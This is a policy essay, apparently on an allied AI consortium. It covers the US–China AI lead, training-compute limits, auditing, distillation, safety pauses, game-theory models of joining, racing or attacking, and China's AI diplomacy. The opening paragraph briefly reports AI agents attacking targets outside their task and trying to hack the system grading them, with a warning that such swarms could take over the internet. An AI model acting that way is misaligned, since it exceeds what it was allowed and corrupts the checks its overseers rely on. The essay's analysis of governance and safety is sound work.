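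Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the kind of warning that might call for such a pause. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, if it behaved as badly, could take over the entire internet. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

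### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the lead in months are rough, but they are the most useful here. In May 2026, the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American companies were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. The same month, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months. All three estimates are well short of the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

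Test scores make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These percentages do not translate into months, and scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks. The scores may also leave out models that companies have not released publicly.

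The gap was much wider in a test of one dangerous ability, carrying out cyberattacks. In July, British and American government testers assessed this ability in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A consortium would probably care more about this result than about a general ranking, because it would want to keep such abilities from outsiders.

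The American advantage in chips is larger than the advantage in models. The Oxford blueprint puts US AI compute at about 4.7 times China's in October 2025. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei makes 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightened its restrictions further.

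The Huawei comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, and the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, where American rules did not cover remote use.

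Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

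### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In one scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls, stopped most smuggling and prevented Chinese companies from copying its models. American models are 12–24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this time to set the rules for AI. The lead also gives the United States leverage to win China's cooperation on AI safety.

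In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up some of the difference by putting AI to use faster, including in its armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries with cheap models that are good enough. Anthropic expects such close competition to make companies in both countries release models faster and take fewer precautions.

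Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against copying would protect its products. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, which would help it sell Claude abroad. The paper doesn't consider that China could keep up despite tighter controls by improving its algorithms, or that it could fall behind even if controls aren't tightened.

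Anthropic's statements about algorithms are hard to reconcile. The May paper attributes most past gains in AI ability to greater compute. But in December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better algorithms. If that is right, export controls would slow China's own discoveries but do much less to stop it from copying American ones.

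### A training limit that wears away

Kaplan's figures suggest that the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, 10²⁷ operations per training run, is already too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that this total includes the later stages of training, and called it bad news for agreements that rely on measuring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

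A Chinese company with methods as good as Anthropic's could therefore have matched most of the 2026 Claude models using a tenth of the permitted compute, and China would still have been in good standing.

The limit would also become looser every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁷/6ᵗ operations after *t* years. This falls to 10²⁶ when 6ᵗ = 10, so

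*t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

At the slower rate that CNAS cited, with the requirement halving every eight months, the same fall would take about 27 months.

| Time from now | Operations needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Operations needed if they halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
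| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

### Revising and checking the limit

The draft lets the project change the threshold as algorithms improve, but sets no timetable. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the project would have to cut the threshold to a sixth every year to keep the permitted level of ability constant. Governments could write a schedule of cuts into the treaty, so members would not have to argue over each one and outsiders could plan ahead. But nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, so members would also need a way to correct the schedule.

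Every cut in the limit would make inspection harder. Suppose a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁷ operations would keep 100,000 such chips busy for about 290 days, and inspectors could hardly miss a data centre of that size. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 1,000 chips for the same time. Many more data centres have 1,000 chips than 100,000, and inspectors would have to find out what each one was computing. At the sixfold rate, the limit would need to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half years.

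Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms at this stage would not weaken the limit, because it depends on how well the model predicts text, not on training compute. But Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code.

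Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead restrict the share of compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. Companies would log every task with the chip-hours it used, and independent auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In a blog version, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

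The auditors would need a definition of capabilities research that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI.

Auditors would have to work inside the companies to check any of this. In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, like the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists figures these evaluators could verify, including how a company divides its compute. A consortium could require its members' companies to admit them. To confirm that China was in good standing, the consortium would need similar access to Chinese companies, which is a much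 bigger demand than counting chips.

### Copying, open weights and theft

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

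Distillation is a problem for Forethought's plan because the project would sell access to some of its models to countries in good standing. Any customer could collect the models' answers and use them to train its own model. The project could keep its newest models from these customers, but good standing would then be worth less to them.

Open-weight releases would erode the lead even faster, because rivals would get the model itself, not just its answers. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote before the project releases weights, but it does not stop members' companies from releasing models they have trained below the limit. The US government has a reason to encourage such releases. The House committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap and nearly as good as the best. It recommended building an American alternative,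 which Chinese developers could also download.

Someone who stole a secret model's weights could immediately run the model and use it for AI research, but would still need compute to train a successor. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, since one of the main reasons it gave for delaying its next model was to protect its weights better.

### Would a leader spend its lead on caution?

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for that model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on the post said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

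The six-week delay is between a ninth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead. This roughly fits Amodei's suggestion to ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. But Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

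Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days. According to Lifland, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the longer wait would delay it by about two months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near a precipice.

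A lead over China would not by itself make an American company more cautious, because its closest competitors are also American. Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that companies and countries are all under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A joint project with a monopoly would end the race among the members' companies, while a coordinating coalition would have to impose the same delays on all of them.

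Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lead of 12–24 months might be enough, provided the members spent nearly all of it on caution, but the present lead of 6–12 months would probably be too short. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the United States should pause AI research now and seek an agreement with China. If he is right, even the lead in Anthropic's better scenario would be too short.

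### Larger training runs

MacAskill would extend the lead by making the project's training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. Suppose a rival had equally good algorithms but could afford only the smaller run. With algorithms improving at the sixfold rate, it would need about 7 months to make up a threefold difference in compute and 15 months for a tenfold one. If its compute also grew by, say, 2.4 times a year, it would need about 5 and 10 months. The members could pause for roughly that long before the rival caught up.

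The larger runs would also bring AGI forward. On the same assumptions, the members would reach any given level of ability 7 to 15 months early, so a pause of equal length would only return them to the original date. MacAskill would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over its development. This makes sense if researchers learn much more about safety once they have powerful systems to study. Amodei believes they do. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But without a pause, the larger runs would leave the members less time to make AI safe.

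MacAskill acknowledges that governments might find it very hard to put $1 trillion into a single project, let alone $10 trillion, so he would start fairly soon. Governments could relieve some shortages by ordering chips years in advance, commissioning power stations and relaxing planning rules. But voters who had paid for this might object to a long pause. Kaplan's account of recent progress suggests that larger training runs may be the wrong priority. If better algorithms now matter most, the project might gain a longer lead by giving its researchers more compute for experiments.

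Even if the allies helped pay for a longer lead, they might have no say in how it was used. The United States could end a pause with its own votes alone, unless the project's scaling policy required otherwise.

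## What decides whether an excluded power joins, races or attacks?

An excluded power can join the consortium, or at least keep to its limits and stay in good standing. It can race to build its own comparable system. Or it can attack the project, by sabotage or open force, before the members finish. Political scientists developed much of the theory of such choices by studying navies, borders and nuclear weapons.

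### The security dilemma

Governments that want only to be safe can still frighten one another into an arms race. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this happens because many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary warned that if it ever became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain.

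An allied AI project would create the same problem. The members might want a long lead so they could be careful, but Beijing would see its rivals gaining a technology that might overwhelm it.

Jervis compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, every hunter does best if all cooperate, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a rabbit instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

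The AI race could resemble either game, according to Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing an accelerating one still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. If its rival is careful, a country gains by accelerating when

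(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the left side equals 16. If *c* is below 16, both countries will accelerate whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 16, each will be careful if it expects the other to be careful and accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate, as in the stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation would require ways to verify what both sides are doing.

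Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. A country may therefore benefit from making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. Jervis also favoured inspection and splitting one large deal into many small ones, so that neither side could lose much at any step. A consortium could repeatedly exchange a little access for a little restraint, instead of promising membership at the end.

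Reassurance has its own risk. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their concessions helped him.

### Why governments miss a bargain

War harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach one.

One factor is that governments have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not have proved its strength without revealing how it planned to win. Similarly, a consortium might discourage a rival from racing by demonstrating its best system, but the demonstration could also help the rival copy it.

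The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong incentive to break that promise. Fearon did not think this caused the war by itself, but it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

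Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose war would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the two states are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one will prefer to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

The shift must exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and no shift is large enough if war would destroy half or more. All-out war between nuclear powers is therefore hard to explain in this way, but an attack on a few data centres might destroy much less if it did not escalate.

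AGI could shift power unusually far and fast. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

Fearon himself argued in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fear of a rival's AGI justifies neither intensive racing nor a preemptive attack, because AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, without ever having rehearsed the operation. The threatened state could respond with decoys, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory in advance. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny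 economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

In the same volume, Karl Mueller replied in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expects AGI to make its rival unbeatable may attack even if Fearon is right.

Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state can sometimes overcome a commitment problem, and so avoid an attack, by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do this with territory, expecting a state that gained land to let its rivals gain some too. A consortium could do something similar by giving an excluded power chips or a share of the data centres before AGI arrived. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that promises alone are unlikely to work, because no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

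### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would sacrifice to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

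The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up at safety levels that none would want to change alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The table below gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

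| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capability usually makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that has no need to take risks.

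The model gives some support to a consortium that merges its members' projects. If all capabilities are known and enmity (*e*) is 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. But excluding China might also increase enmity. With five teams and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 45%, so a merger that left two teams but doubled *e* to 1 would lower the risk by only three percentage points.

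The result about information seems to contradict the case for inspection. It also conflicts with Sarah Kreps's argument, in the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, that the main danger comes from a long period in which governments are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI. The disagreement arises because Armstrong and colleagues consider only one danger, unsafe AI. The teams in their model cannot sign agreements or attack each other, so a misjudgement cannot start a war. Inspectors who reported only whether each side was following the safety rules might reassure rivals without revealing who was ahead.

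### An illustrative model

A small model can compare joining, racing and attacking. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what any government thinks. Let *V* be the value of leading in AI and *L* the payoff of being left behind.

| Option | Payoff | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Join | *qsV* + (1 − *q*)*L* | *s* is the share of *V* that the founders promise, and *q* the chance that they keep the promise |
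| Race | *pV* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* | *p* is the chance of winning, and *C* the cost of racing |
| Attack | *rS* + (1 − *r*)*L* − *K* | *r* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *S* the value of preserving the present balance of power, and *K* the cost of attacking, including retaliation |

Joining, racing and attacking can each end in *L*, because the founders may break their promise, the excluded power may lose the race or its attack may fail. In all the cases below, *V* is 100, *C* is 5, *S* is 40, *r* is 0.5 and *K* is 30.

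| Case | *L* | *p* | *s* | *q* | Join | Race | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor offer, mild loss | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15 | **23** | −5 |
| Good offer, mild loss | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | **28** | 23 | −5 |
| Distrust, severe loss | −200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −178 | −175 | **−110** |

With the poor offer, joining is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and racing is worth 23. Joining would be worth only 20 even if the founders were certain to keep their promise, so they would have to offer more. If they promise 30%, joining becomes the best choice once the excluded power thinks they are more than 65% likely to keep their word.

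A government might face a loss of −200 if it expects falling behind to end its independence. All its options look terrible, and it chooses to attack even though the attack has only an even chance of success. A more generous offer would hardly help, because with *q* at 0.1, promising the whole of *V* would raise the payoff of joining only from −178 to −170. Greater trust would help far more. If *q* rose above about 0.41, joining would beat attacking at the same share.

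The fear of losing therefore matters as much as the offer, but it does not always lead to an attack. If *L* falls to −200 in the poor-offer case and nothing else changes, joining is worth −90, attacking −110 and racing −145, so the excluded power joins. As *L* gets worse, the choice depends increasingly on which option is most likely to keep the power from being left behind, and so on which of *q*, *p* and *r* is highest.

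Amodei's plan to keep increasing the disadvantages of staying out would therefore favour joining only if the excluded power trusted the founders' promise more than its own ability to win the race or stop the project. Otherwise the plan could provoke the racing or attack it was meant to prevent. Forethought's promise to respect the sovereignty of states in good standing would make *L* less severe, but only for governments that believed it.

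The members could also make an attack less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the systems behind AI more resilient, which would lower *r*. In the severe-loss case, *r* would have to fall below about 23%, or *K* rise above 95, before the excluded power gave up on attacking. It would then race, because racing would still be slightly better for it than joining. To get it to join, the members would also have to make a believable offer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence could allow time to find solutions through cooperation.

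### What the model leaves out

An excluded government could combine these strategies by joining while keeping a secret project, or by racing while preparing sabotage in case it fell behind. It could also change course. In a model by Abraham and colleagues where countries choose again in each round, cooperation was easier to sustain if AGI was unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brought large benefits in the meantime. An offer of membership might therefore work better while AGI still seems distant.

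If China and Russia were both excluded, a successful attack by one would preserve the balance of power for both, so each might prefer the other to take the risk. If one joined the consortium, the other would have fewer partners and might become more afraid of being left behind.

**Domestic politics.** In the model, each country is a single decision-maker. Fearon made the same simplification, but acknowledged that leaders may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Leaders who expected to lose power might also put *L* much lower than their citizens would. Powell showed that rival factions within a state can cause a war that a united government would have avoided, because the factions cannot commit to how they will divide the benefits at home.

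Governments choose according to the probabilities they believe, even when those beliefs are wrong. If an attack in the severe-loss case really had a 10% chance of success, its expected value would be −206, making it the worst option. A government that wrongly put the chance at 50% would still attack.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the US-China race can create conditions for cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also models such a risk, giving both sides a payoff of zero if an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe.

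A small risk of an accident can change the decision. Suppose racing in the poor-offer case added a 5% chance of an accident that reduced the excluded power's payoff by 200. The expected payoff of racing would fall from 23 to 13, and joining, at 15, would become the best choice. Only the risk added by racing affects the choice between the two, because an accident in the consortium's own project would harm the excluded power whether it joined or raced. A government that thought the consortium was reckless might see the danger of such an accident as another reason to attack.

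## Would China accept junior membership?

Junior membership means belonging to the consortium without the votes or veto that the leading members hold. Nobody has offered this to China, so Beijing has not had to respond. Its statements on AI governance and its record as a minor partner in other international projects give some idea of how it would respond.

### China's public position

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China called on governments to respect one another's sovereignty, keep AI under human control and test systems according to their risk. China also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and supported creating an international governing institution through the UN.

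China followed with an action plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation for AI. Most of the plan concerned development: data centres, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. On safety, China proposed classifying systems by risk and sharing information about threats, but it did not propose a limit on training runs.

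China's complaint is therefore mainly about who makes the rules. On 16 November 2026, the day after the San Francisco Declaration, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about it. She replied that AI belonged to everyone and that governments should avoid "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). She threatened no response. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that two days later, just before he met President Trump, Xi called for closer coordination on AI among Asia-Pacific economies.

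The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily was blunter in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), which described the ten signatories as building "an exclusive small circle". In the Chinese version, published in *正听*, Zhang (2026) argued that a few countries must not turn participation in AI governance into a privilege they grant to others, and that China would not leave the initiative in key parts of the industry to anyone else. Junior membership is close to what Zhang rejects, though a newspaper commentary does not commit the government.

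### The organisation China founded

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names officials from Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. Brazil and South Africa also signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined soon afterwards. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, notes that most members have limited technical abilities. No Western country belongs, and India's World expects none to join.

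Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the charter article by article. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source development. Any state may apply, and a Council of all members decides on applications.

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation but has no veto in it, at least on paper. The organisation's Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November. If all of them ratify, 26 will make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China does host the headquarters, however, and will probably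 pay for much of the work.

China can do without a veto because the organisation has little power over its members. Its listed functions would not let it limit training runs, inspect data centres or own a model, though Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding rules. CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, called its immediate powers modest but saw the organisation as China's most serious attempt so far to write technology rules instead of following them.

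China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first country to ratify, and the agreement takes effect after three have done so.

In principle, China could belong to both this organisation and an allied consortium, because they would do different jobs. The State Department's draft letter of August would rule that out for members of Pax Silica. If Washington applied the same rule to a consortium, China would have to leave the Shanghai-based organisation to join, and the charter requires at least a year's notice. Leaving would also let down the countries China had recruited. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that the organisation attracts members mainly by offering them AI capabilities, and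 that Washington's rapid changes of policy may make China look like the steadier partner.

China's organisation promotes open-source development, while a consortium would keep its strongest weights secret. This difference may be shrinking, since Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some leading Chinese models, according to an August Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

### What Chinese scholars say

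Several Chinese scholars favour international work on AI. Zhou Mi, of the commerce ministry's research institute, said in August that no country, including China and the United States, could balance AI development and safety by itself. Hu Qimu, of a forum on the digital economy, argued that a blockade would push China to build an AI industry less dependent on Western technology, which would harm American companies in the long run. *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗* (Wang and Shen, 2026) includes both comments, which the state newspaper Global Times had collected for an article accusing Washington of technological bullying.

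The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, went further on safety in July 2025, when he joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in Shanghai in calling for international limits on dangerous AI behaviour that governments could verify. Fudan University reported that Liu Yuanchun, president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, praised the 2026 Shanghai conference as a new platform for developing and governing AI jointly.

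These scholars did not argue that China should join a body led by Washington, and some prominent figures would rather build up the institutions China already leads. In *China-led SCO is a critical salve*, Wang wrote that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group of mostly Asian states, shows "alternatives exist" to the Western-led order. The essay is not about AI, but its argument applies easily to an AI consortium.

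### What MacAskill's design would give China

MacAskill would invite China to join as a non-founding member because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders, for China's sake, but Forethought's draft treaty would let it join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics and in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. China already belongs to APEC alongside Taiwan on those terms, so this part of the plan may work.

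China could also stay outside and remain in good standing.

| | Founding member | China as a non-founding member | China outside, in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | In proportion to shares | In proportion to shares | Probably none |
| Counts towards the required two-thirds of founders | Yes | No | No |
| Kill switch and part of the key to the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Project data centres on its territory | Yes | No | No |
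| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of profits | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the reserved 10% |
| Promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right to buy chips would be China's best reason to join rather than just stay in good standing as a non-member. Either way, it would have to accept the project's limit on training runs.

China would receive about 0.9% of the equity for free, mostly because half of the reserved shares go to countries by population. It could also buy some of the 23% on sale. If members paid in proportion to their shares, buying the whole 23% would cost $230 billion for a $1 trillion training run.

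Even if China bought all 23% and every share in the project counted in the vote, it would not have a veto. Blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than 33.3%, so China would be over 10 points short. With the eight smaller founders it would have 38%, enough to block. If those eight had equal shares, China would need six of them.

China's votes could therefore matter most to American allies. If the treaty left out MacAskill's separate founders' condition, as the draft does, the eight allies could block the United States with China's help but not with their own 15% alone. Washington might want to keep China's share small for this reason, while an ally that wanted to restrain Washington might want to let China in.

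If the treaty included the founders' condition, any four founders could block a major decision, but China could not block any decision without them. As a founder, New Zealand would therefore have more formal power over superintelligence than China.

### Galileo and BeiDou

Europe built Galileo, a satellite navigation system, to avoid depending on the American GPS. In October 2003 China agreed to invest about €200 million in it, or about 6% of the then-expected cost of a little over €3 billion. In 2004 a Chinese state agency joined the body that managed the system's development.

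Europe kept the most sensitive parts for itself. Only EU governments and users they authorised would have access to the encrypted signal, which was designed to keep working in a crisis. At the end of 2006 the EU closed the management body and gave its work to an EU agency in which China had no seat. Talks with private investors collapsed the following year, and the EU decided to pay for the satellites itself, which left little room for a foreign shareholder. Chinese officials complained that their money had bought them hardly any influence.

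China already had its own navigation system, BeiDou. It had launched the first experimental satellites in 2000 and began work on a second generation in 2004, while it was joining Galileo. In April 2007 it launched a satellite using frequencies that overlapped with those Europe planned for its encrypted signal. Neither side could jam the other's signal there in a war without also harming its own. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

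China had started on both generations of BeiDou before Europe excluded it from Galileo, so the dates do not support some accounts that treat BeiDou as a response to that exclusion. The exclusion probably made BeiDou more urgent and ended any chance that China would rely on Galileo instead.

China also learned from the partnership. Reuters reported in 2013 that China had bought atomic clocks, which satellites need to measure position accurately, from a Swiss company that supplied Galileo. The founders of an AI consortium would fear that China would likewise join, study the project and then leave to finish its own.

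### The IMF and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The People's Republic took over China's seat in the IMF and the World Bank in 1980. By 2010 it had the world's second-largest economy but only 3.8% of the votes in the IMF. The IMF's members agreed that year to raise its share to about 6.1%, but the change needed approval from the US Congress, which came only in December 2015. The World Bank agreed the same year as the IMF to raise China's share, from 2.8% to 4.4%. The IMF's most important decisions require 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5%.

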